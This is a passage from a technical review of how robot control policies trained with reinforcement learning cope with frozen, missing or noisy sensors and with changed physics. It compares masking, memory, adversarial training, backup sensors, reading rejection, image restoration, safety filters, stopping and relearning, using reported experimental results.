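Masking can also reduce performance with healthy sensors. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, trained a real two-armed robot from demonstrations on six tasks. In their fault test, all camera input had a 10 percent chance of disappearing each time the policy planned its next batch of movements. The ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with working cameras and in 2 of 30 with the fault. The researchers then estimated which input the policy depended on most, dropped that input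 during training, and added a term that spread the dependence more evenly. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the fault. Dropping inputs at random, without the extra term, produced a policy that failed many of the tasks even with working cameras.

### Hiding the sensor that matters most

Random masking hides all entries equally often, although a policy may depend on only a few. In *AdMissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) instead hide the important entries more often. They replace one entry with zero for the whole of each training episode and flag it as missing. Every 5,000 steps, they pause training to measure the policy's average return with each entry missing in turn, then make the probability of hiding each entry inversely proportional to that return.

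Suppose a policy observes three entries and earns 3,000 when the first is missing, 1,500 when the second is missing and 300 when the third is missing. The weights are in the ratio 1:2:10, so the program hides the third entry in 77 percent of the following episodes. It still hides the other two sometimes, because a policy trained with only one entry missing can lose its ability to work without the others.

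The researchers trained SAC with this method and with uniform masking on three simulated walking robots, then compared the returns with the most damaging observation entry missing. Their method did better on all three, and its advantage grew with the size of the observation vector, from 11 entries on Hopper to 105 on Ant. On Ant, the uniformly masked policy failed catastrophically without that entry. Uniform masking hides any particular one of Ant's 105 entries in fewer than 1 in 100 episodes, which may be too rare for the policy to learn to do without it. An average over all missing sensors would barely show this weakness, so testers should also report the return for the worst one.

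The method needs many extra simulations. If an Ant episode lasts 1,000 steps, running one test episode for each of the 105 entries takes 105,000 steps, or 21 times the 5,000 training steps between updates. Stahlhofen and colleagues tested only one missing entry at a time. They also did not report returns with all sensors working, so the method's effect on performance without faults is unknown.

### Memory

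A policy with memory can estimate a missing quantity from earlier readings and its own commands. *MEMBOT* trains such a policy in two phases, on simulated arm tasks with observations of 39 numbers. In the first phase, some observations are hidden, and a memory network learns from expert demonstrations on several tasks to imitate the expert's actions and reconstruct the true observation. In the second, SAC trains the network further on one task at a time, over 100,000 steps.

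The test replaced the whole observation with zeros at random steps. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for three tasks. Two policies had memory, one based on a simple state-space model and one on an LSTM, a common recurrent network.

| Task | Policy | All observations | 80% of observations | 50% of observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | State-space memory | 95.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
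| | LSTM memory | 51.2 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| | No memory | 46.2 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| Press a handle | State-space memory | 82.0 | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| | LSTM memory | 47.9 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| | No memory | 39.3 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Close a drawer | State-space memory | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| | LSTM memory | 72.1 | 71.5 | 65.8 |
| | No memory | 63.5 | 54.5 | 37.3 |

The researchers report that policies kept up to 80 percent of peak performance with half of the observations missing, but only the drawer task supports that. On the other two tasks, the best policy lost about nine tenths of its success rate. The policy can probably still close the drawer because roughly the same push works from most starting positions. The researchers suggest instead that the arm can use readings of its own joints when vision fails, but the test removed those readings too. With complete observations, memory did not consistently reduce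 performance. The state-space policy did worse than the policy without memory on the drawer task but much better on the other two.

The type of memory also matters. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with several kinds of network on four simulated robots. Groups of sensors failed together, and the policy received zeros and flags in place of their readings. A transformer that processes a window of recent observations had the highest median return on all four robots. Recurrent networks, which compress the past into a running summary, were often no better than a network without memory. The researchers suggest that missing readings corrupt the summary, while a transformer can pick out the useful earlier observations. When every sensor worked, the network without memory was often the best, so adding memory can lower performance in that case.

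A failed sensor group in this test recovered with probability 0.9 at each step, so outages lasted about 1.1 steps on average. Each sensor was down nearly 40 percent of the time, but such brief outages are closer to flicker than to a dead sensor.

The researchers also prove an upper limit on the expected loss of return:

expected loss ≤ L₁L₂/(1 − γ) × Σᵢ dᵢhᵢ

Here dᵢ is the fraction of time that sensor i is down and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L₁ measures how strongly the return depends on the action, and L₂ how strongly the action depends on the readings. The limit depends on total downtime and not on the length of outages, but its proof assumes that the state is independent of which sensors are down. A long outage breaks that assumption because the state grows unchecked during it. In the one-number loop, for example, fifty dropped readings in a row let the error grow about a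 hundred times larger than fifty scattered ones.

### Training against small deliberate errors

Adversarial training prepares a policy for a different fault, a small error in every entry of the observation, chosen to do the most damage. Its mathematical basis is the state-adversarial MDP described earlier. The older procedure trains an adversary to minimise the return of a fixed policy, then trains the policy against that adversary, and repeats. This roughly doubles the number of simulated steps.

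Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, removed the separate adversary. SAC already has a critic, a network that estimates the future return of each action, and the researchers prove that the adversary's value function is the same function with the sign reversed. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Run the policy, partly or entirely on readings with random errors inside the limit, and store the experience.
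2. For each stored state, search for the false reading inside the limit that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated return.
3. Update the critic as if the sensors gave this worst reading some of the time and a random one otherwise.
4. Update the policy to choose good actions under the same mixture, and return to step 1.

The table shows average returns over 20 episodes for ordinary SAC and for this version. The last column gives the lowest return under any attack the researchers tried.

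| Robot and error limit | Training | No errors | Random errors | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ordinary | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| | Adversarial | 6,027 | 5,900 | 4,647 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 |
| | Adversarial | 3,297 | 3,297 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Ordinary | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 |
| | Adversarial | 5,901 | 5,904 | 3,442 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Ordinary | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 |
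| | Adversarial | 6,332 | 5,129 | 1,487 |

On HalfCheetah, adversarial training reduced the return with healthy sensors by 45 percent. The resulting policy also did worse than the ordinary one under random errors, and did better only under deliberate attacks. On Ant, adversarial training reduced the return by about 4 percent and made the policy far better under both random noise and attacks. On Walker2d, a simpler method did better than adversarial training. It penalises the policy for changing its action when the reading changes slightly, and it kept a return of 5,180 under the worst attack.

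The penalty makes the policy react more smoothly, while training against an adversary can also change its plan. As with the narrow bridge discussed earlier, the best response to unreliable readings may be a safer route, and Nakanishi and colleagues point out that smoothing the policy's reactions isn't enough to find it. But adversarial training prepares the policy only for errors within the limit, and the error from a frozen joint sensor soon grows to many times such limits.

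### Why a flag does not prepare a policy for a frozen reading

In masked training, the policy has to act on the other sensors when a flag marks one as missing. When the flag marks a sensor as present, its reading is always correct, so training rewards the policy for using it fully. If a shoulder sensor freezes at 0.38, the reading is still plausible and the flag still marks the sensor as present. Training has not discouraged the policy from acting on that reading.

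Masking works as intended only if a detector detects the freeze and changes the flag, and stale readings are among the hardest faults to catch.

The camera study by Suh and colleagues comes close to testing this directly. They fine-tuned π0.5 again on demonstrations, this time replacing some camera images with black ones. The policy received no separate flag for missing images, but an all-black image is itself an obvious marker. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes on one group of tasks, for policies that also received the arm's position.

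| Images blacked out in training | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera, 10% | 96.0 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera, 20% | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera, 20% | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either camera, 10% each | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

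Blackout training did not reduce success with working cameras, and it made the policy largely tolerant of the blackouts it was trained on. It also helped partly with freezing, which seems to contradict the argument about flags. The last row suggests an explanation. When only the scene camera ever went black, the policy could learn to depend less on that camera, which also protects it from a frozen scene image. When either camera could go black, the policy had to use whichever image was not black, including a frozen one. The scene camera was black in 10 percent of samples in both the second row and the last, yet success with a frozen scene camera was 34.3 percent in the second row and 12.7 percent in the last.

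GR00T, the other model, followed the same pattern. Scene blackouts in training raised its success with a frozen scene camera from 7.3 to 58.0 percent, while blackouts of both cameras left it at 7.3 percent. On these tasks, no training recipe helped GR00T with a frozen wrist camera. Safety gains were also uneven. For π0.5, scene blackouts in training cut the share of episodes with disturbed objects under a frozen scene camera from 25.3 to 6.0 percent. When the policy had no readings of the arm's position, wrist blackouts in training reduced excess joint speed under a frozen wrist camera but raised the share of steps with unwanted contact from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

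Suh and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. When an image was all black or exactly repeated the previous one, their program replaced its embedding (the network's internal representation of the image) with the average embedding of normal training images. With the scene camera frozen from the start, this raised π0.5's successes from 9 to 102 of 150 episodes. The average embedding holds no current information about the scene, so most of the harm must have come from the outdated content. With the wrist camera frozen, successes rose from 0 to 39.

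The replacement could also do harm. When the wrist camera froze just after the gripper closed, the replacement cut successes from 103 to 71, because the frozen image was still mostly right. When the scene camera went black, the replacement raised success but also increased the share of episodes with disturbed objects from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. The next section covers when a controller should replace a reading at run time.

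The most obvious way to prepare a policy for a frozen camera is to train it on outdated images. In 10 percent of training samples, the researchers replaced one camera's image with one from 4 to 32 frames earlier, but kept the correct action for the present moment. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 4 to 22 percent, but success with a frozen wrist camera rose only from 0 to 2 percent. These results come from a short training run, with 50 episodes per condition, and from a weak policy that succeeded in 42 percent of fault-free episodes without the old images and 36 percent with them. The same method applied to a competent policy kept its fault-free success at 98.7 percent, but raised success with a frozen scene camera only from 0 to 7.3 percent and did not improve success with a frozen wrist camera.

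Old images may help so little because a single old image looks normal, and a policy without memory can recognise it as old only when it conflicts with the policy's other inputs. Adding a flag for whether each image was current produced differences too small to be reliable.

It might be better to train a policy that has memory on sensor readings that freeze at random moments without being flagged. The policy could then learn that a healthy reading should change when the arm moves. The memory experiments above do not test this, because they replaced lost readings with zeros.

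### Training for changed physics

Training for dynamics faults changes the simulated machine instead of the readings. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength at the start of each episode, and the policy learns to earn a good average return over the whole range. A robust MDP plans for the worst case instead:

find the π that maximises [ min over p in P of the expected return ]

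where P is a set of possible transition rules. The formula resembles the objective of adversarial observation training, but the opponent here chooses how the machine moves, while the readings stay true. Exact methods for robust MDPs mostly work only on small or linear problems, so researchers often train a second network that pushes or disturbs the robot. Varying the physics during training mainly slowed learning in the tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described earlier.

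*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* shows that accurate sensor readings make it easier for a policy to learn to handle dynamics faults. Its floating robot must stay within 5 centimetres of a goal for 50 steps with up to four of its eight thrusters weak, dead or jammed open. The policy receives 15 correct numbers about the robot's position, direction and speed, and no information about the thrusters.

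The researchers trained the policy with PPO, which uses a critic to estimate how well an episode will go. They gave the critic the true condition of every thruster. Without this information, the critic cannot distinguish the effects of a bad action from those of a broken thruster, so its feedback to the policy is unreliable. The robot does not need the critic after training, so it needs no thruster sensors.

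| Trained with failures | Who receives the thrusters' condition | Memory | Success with four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody | No | 4.8% |
| Yes | Nobody | Yes | 4.0% at best |
| Yes | Critic, in training only | No | 66.4% |
| Yes | Critic, in training only | Yes | 70.2% |
| Yes | Critic in training, policy always | Yes | 82.4% |

Memory alone did not help, and adding it to the informed critic gained less than 4 points. Even a policy with no memory compensated for most failures, because it could tell from its readings that the robot was drifting off course, whatever the cause. The one-number loop tolerated a weak motor for the same reason. With one failure or none, the policies with informed critics succeeded every time, so the training did not measurably lower the success rate on a healthy robot. The study took place entirely in simulation.

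The best policy succeeded in 96.2 percent of episodes when four thrusters were weakened, but in 52.2 percent when four were dead. With four dead, the policy that always received the thrusters' condition succeeded in 80.1 percent, so estimating a severe fault explicitly can help. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes several spacecraft controllers that do this. In one, a recurrent network estimates how much strength each actuator has lost and passes the estimate to the policy.

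*CAPABLE* (2026) addresses a failed joint on a robot arm by adding a small correction to the commands of a fixed vision-language-action model. The correcting policy infers the fault's effects from the arm's past movements, and *CAPABLE* tests it on joints that never failed in training.

An informed critic could also make training under sensor faults more reliable, but it would not give the policy information missing from its readings. A policy without memory that receives only a frozen reading would still lack the information it needs.

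### Transfer between sensor faults and changed physics

Few studies directly test whether training for one kind of fault helps with the other. The one-number loop suggests that the two kinds of training can change the best gain in opposite directions. Training for noise lowers it to about 0.16, while training for an error that may grow by as much as 1.5 per step, as in a robust MDP, raises it to about 1.0. The table shows how each gain performs under other faults.

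| Trained for | Gain | Loss per step from sensor noise | State after 50 steps, sensor frozen at 0.1 | Error factor if growth is 1.3 | Error factor if the motor is at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.6 | 1.47σ² | −58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Sensor noise | 0.16 | 0.28σ² | −7 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Fast growth | 1.0 | 4.73σ² | −105 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An error factor above 1 means the error grows without limit, so the policy trained only for noise fails under both dynamics faults, which the original policy handled easily. The policy trained for fast growth recovers faster from both, but it loses three times as much reward to noise as the original and ends with a larger error when the sensor freezes. A larger network with memory may reduce this conflict, because it can average out noise and still react strongly to a lasting error.

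Memory does not solve every case. Suppose a policy trained with random motor offsets has learned to keep pushing until its reading is 0. If its sensor then develops a bias b, the policy will hold the reading at 0 and leave the true state at −b, which is hardly better than the −1.2b of the original policy.

Nakanishi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from larger systems. They cite a theoretical result that SAC's training objective, which rewards some randomness in the actions, makes policies robust to certain changes in the dynamics. Yet ordinary SAC scored below zero under their worst observation attacks on HalfCheetah and Ant, and it kept nearly all of its return only on Hopper. They did not test these policies on changed physics, so the results show only that the theoretical protection does not reliably extend to false readings.

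A designer can train a policy for both kinds of fault at once. Peri and colleagues trained the masked Cassie policy first with randomised physics and then with random pushes as well, and it walked on the real robot with four dead sensors. They did not separate the effects of the two kinds of training, so the result shows that the two are compatible, but not whether either helps with the other's faults.

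## Replacing a reading, rejecting it or stopping

Once a monitor raises an alarm about a sensor, the controller can switch to a second sensor, estimate the value, discard the reading, repair it, filter the policy's decisions or stop the machine. Most of these responses assume that the sensor is wrong, so they can do harm when the physics has changed and the reading is right.

### A second sensor

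Switching to a healthy duplicate is the simplest response, because the policy receives the same kind of observation vector as in training. The difficulty is deciding which sensors deserve a duplicate. Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, treat this as a budget problem for a fixed policy. Sensor i fails at the start of an episode with probability dᵢ and then reports zeros until the end. A backup lowers that probability to dᵢ², because both copies have to fail. If xᵢ is 1 for a sensor with a backup and 0 otherwise, cᵢ is the backup's cost and C is the budget, the task is to

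choose x to maximise the expected return, subject to Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ ≤ C

There are 2ⁿ combinations of failures with n sensors, too many to test, so the researchers run the policy with each single sensor missing and with each pair missing, and ignore episodes in which three or more fail.

Pairs of backups matter because the value of two is not the sum of their separate values. Suppose two sensors each fail with probability 0.2 and the policy earns 100 if at least one of them works. One backup raises the expected return from 96 to 99.2, and the second adds only 0.64. If the policy needs both sensors, the first backup raises the expected return from 64 to 76.8 and the second raises it to 92.2.

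On a simulated arm that grasps and lifts a cube, the average return was 22.27 without backups, 29.41 with the chosen backups and 30.41 with every sensor duplicated, which would have exceeded the budget. On the one-legged Hopper, the chosen backups recovered a smaller part of the loss, with returns of 1,979 without backups, 2,674 with the chosen backups and 3,221 with every sensor duplicated. On the four smallest tasks, the method found the same best choice as an exhaustive search. The researchers drew the costs and failure probabilities at random, so the results show that the method works but don't show which sensors to duplicate on a real machine.

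The square in dᵢ² is valid only if the two copies of a sensor fail independently. For a sensor that fails in 1 percent of episodes, an independent backup cuts the risk of losing both copies to 0.01 percent. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared cable, the risk is about 0.11 percent, or about eleven times as high.

The formula also assumes that the controller can tell which copy has failed. That is easy when the failed sensor stops sending data. But when one of two sensors freezes, there is no third for a majority vote, so the controller has to switch off the function that depends on them, as Boeing's revised MCAS does.

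A false alarm does almost no harm here, because the backup is as accurate as the original. If the physics has changed, both sensors agree and the switch makes no difference.

### Estimating the missing value

Without a duplicate sensor, the controller can sometimes still calculate the reading from other sensors. In the simplified two-link arm described earlier, the links are equally long, so the line from the shoulder to the gripper points at an angle of θ₁ + θ₂/2. If a camera measures that angle as 0.85 radians and the elbow sensor reads 0.50, the shoulder angle must be 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. This estimate doesn't go out of date, because the camera supplies a new measurement at every step.

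Calculating a replacement reading depends on the arm keeping its shape. Suppose a collision bends the forearm by 0.1 radians at the elbow, and a monitor attributes the mismatch with the camera to a fault in the shoulder sensor. The calculation then replaces a correct shoulder reading with one that is wrong by 0.05 radians.

If no other sensor measures the quantity, the controller has to predict it from the last good reading and the commands since then. In the one-number loop, the error of this prediction grows by 10 percent per step, so an error of 1 centimetre passes 10 centimetres after 25 steps, which is one second on the Fetch arm. In general, an initial error e₀ reaches a limit L after ln(L/e₀)/ln(g) steps, where g is the growth factor. Halving the initial error therefore adds only about seven steps. The table also shows the effect of a model that is wrong by 0.1 centimetres in the same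 direction at every step.

| Growth factor per step | Steps until a 1 cm error passes 10 cm, exact model | The same, model wrong by 0.1 cm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | Never |
| 1.0 | Never | 91 |
| 1.1 | 25 | 18 |
| 1.3 | 9 | 8 |

The time a monitor needs to raise the alarm also affects the estimate that replaces the reading. If the estimate has followed a frozen sensor for eight steps, it is already wrong when the controller starts using it. The controller can avoid this by storing recent readings and commands, then recalculating the estimate from the last reading before the freeze.

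A brief false alarm does little harm. If the controller relies on the model for ten steps, an error of 1 centimetre grows to 2.6 centimetres, and the next accepted reading corrects it. A false alarm does much more harm when the physics has changed. Suppose the motor develops an offset of 0.1 centimetres per step. With its sensor, the loop settles 0.2 centimetres off target. If the monitor classifies the resulting residuals as a sensor fault and the controller switches to the old model, the estimate settles at zero while the true error passes 10 centimetres after 26 steps, because only the sensor registered the offset.

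For cameras, the prediction is a whole image. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a system that stops using such predictions under set conditions. If the wrist camera is lost, the system measures how the picture moved between the last two frames and continues that movement, until the arm has moved too far. If the cameras on the robot's base are lost, it uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from the robot's commands. The wrist camera still works in this case, so the system also has the world model predict the wrist view and compares that prediction with the real picture. After one failed check, it withdraws the base-camera predictions for the rest of the episode, and the policy, which was trained with missing images, continues with the remaining inputs.

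This improved task success under camera loss with both models tested. The comparison with the real wrist view should also catch some changes in the physics, such as a slipping gripper. The tests marked each lost camera as missing, so they do not measure how much a false alarm would hurt performance.

The simplest estimate is the last good reading, which is acceptable only while the true value has barely changed, as with the wrist camera after the gripper closes. When that camera failed at the start in tests by Suh and colleagues, GR00T exceeded a joint speed limit in 82.0 percent of episodes with a frozen image and 3.3 percent with a black one. A controller can therefore hold the last value until the change expected from its commands exceeds the task's tolerance. If a joint turns 0.02 radians per step and the tolerance is 0.05 radians, the limit is passed on the third faulty step.

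### Rejecting a reading that does not fit

A policy with several different sensors can also discard a suspect reading without estimating the correct one. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Detect, Reject, Correct*, did this for a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. A network compresses a colour image, a depth image, force readings and the hand's position into 128 numbers, and a policy trained with SAC acts on those. The network also reconstructs its inputs from the 128 numbers, and if one reconstruction differs too much from the actual input, it drops that input and recalculates the numbers. During training, it drops inputs at random and learns to keep the 128 numbers close to their values with all inputs present.

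The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with 150 trials per figure.

| Corrupted input | Left in | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | not tested |
| Colour image | 29.3 | 80.7 |
| Depth image | 0.7 | 82.0 |
| Force | 81.3 | 78.0 |

A dropped input contributes nothing whether or not it was faulty, so the last column also shows roughly how much a false alarm lasting the whole episode would lower success, about 15 to 19 percentage points. Dropping corrupted force-sensor readings was no better than keeping them. Rejection also depends on the training objective that keeps the 128 numbers close. Without it, dropping a corrupted colour image cut success from 28.0 to 0.7 percent.

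Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, extended the idea to policies that already contain a world model, such as DreamerV3. At each step, the model uses its memory h to predict a probability distribution p(z|h) for its internal description z of the situation. After receiving the readings x, it calculates an updated distribution q(z|h, x). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much distributions differ:

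surprise = KL[ q(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h) ]

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means m apart, this equals m²/(2σ²). A reading that shifts the description by half a standard deviation has a surprise of 0.125, and one that shifts it by five has a surprise of 12.5. With several sensors, the controller proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the surprise for each sensor on its own.
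2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Start with all of them and remove the most surprising, then the next, recalculating the surprise each time.
4. Act on whichever combination had the lowest surprise.

For seven sensors, this takes at most 14 calculations instead of the 128 for trying every subset, and its scores were close to those of the full search. In a driving simulator with up to five corrupted sensors, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent with rejection usually lost much less. Stale frames were the hardest fault, and scores fell steadily as the delay grew. A slightly old picture is probably close to what the model expected, so it causes little surprise.

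The same rule can discard the best evidence when the physics has changed. If a car starts to slide on ice, the sensors that detect the slide will disagree with the model's prediction, while a frozen camera may still agree with it. The rule picks the least surprising combination, so it would then favour the frozen camera.

For a policy with only one sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues use a different test. The world model reconstructs each image without using its memory, and the controller rejects the image if the error is more than five standard deviations above its usual average. The controller then drives on the world model's predictions until it accepts an image again, and realigns the memory with that image. Because the predictions drift, the researchers suggest a cautious action in the meantime, such as pulling over.

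If the errors followed a normal distribution, this threshold would cause about one false rejection every 39 hours at 25 images per second. Real errors may not be normal, and for an arbitrary distribution the only guarantee is that at most 1 in 26 healthy images exceeds the threshold. The test checks each image separately, so it should accept images from a camera frozen on a clean picture. It should also accept ordinary pictures of a car that has begun to handle differently, which is the right outcome.

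Training a detector on known faults is a risky alternative. In a test with three quarters of the images corrupted, a classifier trained to recognise random noise gave an average driving score of 572 under that noise but −578 under glare. Rejecting images according to how surprising they were gave 242 under noise and 100 under glare. The scores varied widely between runs.

### Restoring a corrupted image

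Noise and small blocked patches leave most of an image intact, so discarding the image wastes information. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether cleaning the image is enough, using X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, on 300 simulated tasks. Each task ran twice per strategy, once without an added fault and once with noise and black patches that began as the gripper approached an object, for a total of 1,800 runs across three strategies. The cleaning step fills black patches from the surrounding pixels and then smooths the noise. It ran either on every image or only when a quality check estimated strong noise or a large patch.

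| Strategy | Success without the fault | Success with the fault | Average time per query, without and with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 66.7% | 40.7% | none |
| Every image | 68.3% | 47.3% | 14.6 and 48.9 ms |
| Only after a quality check | 67.0% | 47.7% | 9.1 and 48.8 ms |

Both kinds of cleaning recovered about a quarter of the loss. With the quality check, 33 failures became successes and 12 successes became failures. Neither version reduced success on the runs without the fault, so a false alarm in this test only used a little computing time. The check therefore had no clear advantage over cleaning everything.

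A learned restorer can also run on every frame, as in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026), which puts one in front of the policy. The restorer in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) takes 1.3 milliseconds to process two camera images on a workstation graphics card.

Still, cleaning can remove a real object from the image. The test by Zhang, Jin and colleagues treats a nearly black rectangle as a blocked patch, so a very dark box on the table could trigger it, and the filling step would paint over an obstacle.

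Image restoration doesn't help when the image is accurate but the world has changed. In the same benchmark, moving the target object mid-task was the most damaging event for 11 of 14 policies. The move changes the state, and cleaning the image doesn't correct the arm's old path. *ForkCast* (2026) similarly notes that when the view is blocked or an object has moved, changing the camera view or correcting the arm's motion may help, but neither suits every case. A frozen image is also clean, so an image-quality check doesn't detect it.

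### Filtering the observation or the action

Some machines can neither discard a reading nor wait for a better one. A drone in traffic needs its position even when tall buildings disturb the satellite signal. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two protections for simulated delivery drones. Each drone follows a policy, trained with PPO on exact positions, that chooses every second whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones within 100 metres of each other count as a near collision. A fault of severity R, between 0 and 1, shifts each position coordinate by up to 60R metres and each speed by up to 2R metres per second, in the direction that best hides the danger.

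Both protections first assume the worst case that fits the readings. For an assumed severity of 0.7, each drone could be 42 metres closer and 1.4 metres per second faster than reported. Two drones reported as 200 metres apart and closing head-on at 10 metres per second could therefore be 116 metres apart and closing at 12.8 metres per second.

The action filter then calculates a safety margin, which for a head-on approach is

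h = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

With α at 5 seconds, h is 20,000 for the reported positions and −3,968 for the worst case. The filter overrides the policy's action if it would reduce h to below 80 percent of its current value within one step. The observation filter instead passes the worst-case positions to the policy and never overrides its action.

The action filter made no measurable difference. The observation filter cut near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all severities. Zongo and Wei argue that the policy has learned to resolve encounters over many steps, while the margin covers only the next step, so overriding the policy disrupts a working plan. They add that a learned margin might do better than their hand-designed one. The action filter can also come with a mathematical guarantee, which the observation filter lacks.

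With exact positions, the observation filter raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. That is eight against two over 100 episodes, which is weak evidence. At a fault severity of 0.25, the filter lowered the rate from 0.19 to 0.02. If both figures hold, leaving the filter on permanently reduces near collisions overall only if more than about a quarter of episodes have faults of that severity. Switching it on only after an alarm avoids most of the added near collisions, but the assumed severity has to be high enough. With an assumed severity of 0.1 and a real severity of 0.25, the rate was close to the unfiltered one.

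A dynamics fault undermines the action filter's guarantee, because the filter predicts the next state from how a healthy drone responds. If a weak motor makes the drone brake at half the expected rate, an action that passes the filter's test can still be unsafe. The observation filter would make the drone slow down earlier, which might happen to help, but it doesn't correct for the weak motor.

### Stopping

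Stopping doesn't require knowing which part has failed, but the machine must be able to hold still safely and its brakes must work. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested stopping on a robot arm. When the monitor raises an alarm, it sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints. In 180 runs with faults, the arm left its safe region 83 times without the stop and 19 times with it. The arm finished its task in only 12 of those runs without the stop, and the stop reduced that to 10. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults.

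A false stop matters more when the policy usually succeeds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm ends the attempt, resets the robot and starts again. The break-even rate among attempts that would have succeeded is

f* = p/(1 − p) × dc(T − t) / [1 + c(t′ − T′) + A]

Costs are in units of one reset. Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of those failures that the monitor detects, and c is the cost of one step. A failed attempt lasts T steps, or t steps if the monitor stops it. An attempt that would succeed lasts T′ steps, or t′ steps if a false alarm ends it. A is the average cost of completing the task without a monitor.

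Suppose one attempt in ten fails after 200 steps, a successful attempt takes 100 steps, and a step counts as 0.002 of a reset. Then A is 0.36. Even a detector that recognises every failure at the first step is worth using only if it raises false alarms on at most 3.8 percent of successful attempts. If it detects only half of the failures, and does so after 100 steps, the limit falls to about 1 percent. Using measured values for two strong robot policies, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found limits of 2.0 to 3.3 percent for a detector that recognises every failure at the first step. None of the monitors they tested was clearly worth using on this basis, although most did well on standard measures of detection.

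All the failures in that study were timeouts, which waste time but cause no damage. If each failure in the example also caused damage equivalent to five resets, and an early stop prevented it, the perfect detector could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 35 percent and still be worth using. The alarm threshold therefore has to depend on how much harm a failure does on the particular machine.

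A milder option is to back away and try again without a reset. The same researchers tested a fixed routine that freezes the arm, opens the gripper if it was holding something, pulls back and returns control to the policy. They restored saved states and replayed them many times to find moments when the attempt still had at least an even chance of success. For one policy, 14 of 66 failed attempts had such a moment if the policy continued without the routine, and 33 did when the routine ran first. In other conditions, the routine lowered the chance of recovery.

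The break-even formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a lasting fault, whether a dead encoder or a worn gear, is still there on the next attempt, so resetting only repeats the failure unless someone repairs the machine or the policy learns to work with the fault.

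## Relearning the task after a lasting fault

If nobody can repair the machine soon, the policy can continue training with the fault present. The learner can keep its neural network parameters from the healthy machine, which determine the policy and its estimates of future reward. It can also keep its stored experience, the record of past readings, actions and rewards from which it learns. Schoepp and colleagues tested keeping and discarding each of these, using one sensor fault and one dynamics fault on the same robot arm.

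### The experiment on the Fetch arm

The experiment had three phases:

1. Train a policy on the healthy Fetch arm, with PPO for 6 million steps or SAC for 2 million.
2. Introduce a fault. Either the shoulder-lift sensor reports −1.5 radians from then on, or the elbow moves 0.05 radians further than commanded.
3. Continue training for as long again, after keeping both the parameters and the stored experience, only one of them, or neither.

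The researchers repeated every combination with 30 random seeds. They paused learning at regular intervals and averaged the return over ten test episodes. They tuned the algorithms' settings only on the healthy arm, because an operator would rarely have time to tune them again after a fault. They also assumed that the fault had already been detected.

PPO collects a small batch, uses it for one update and throws it away, so keeping the last batch made almost no difference. SAC instead draws random samples from a large store, the replay buffer, which held 10,000 steps in this task.

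These average returns for PPO come from the revised version of the paper. The last two columns show the returns divided by the 50 steps of an episode, which gives the average reported distance between gripper and target.

| Policy | Return, frozen sensor | Return, slipping elbow | Distance, frozen sensor | Distance, slipping elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old parameters, at onset | −47.7 | −2.0 | 95 cm | 4 cm |
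| New random parameters, at onset | −47.7 | −29.2 | 95 cm | 58 cm |
| Old parameters, after relearning | −47.3 | −0.7 | 95 cm | 1.4 cm |
| New random parameters, after relearning | −20.0 | −0.7 | 40 cm | 1.4 cm |

With the slipping elbow, the old policy still worked fairly well before any relearning, and every starting point led to the same final return. With the frozen sensor, PPO learned almost nothing in 6 million steps if it kept its old parameters, but it learned something if it started with new ones.

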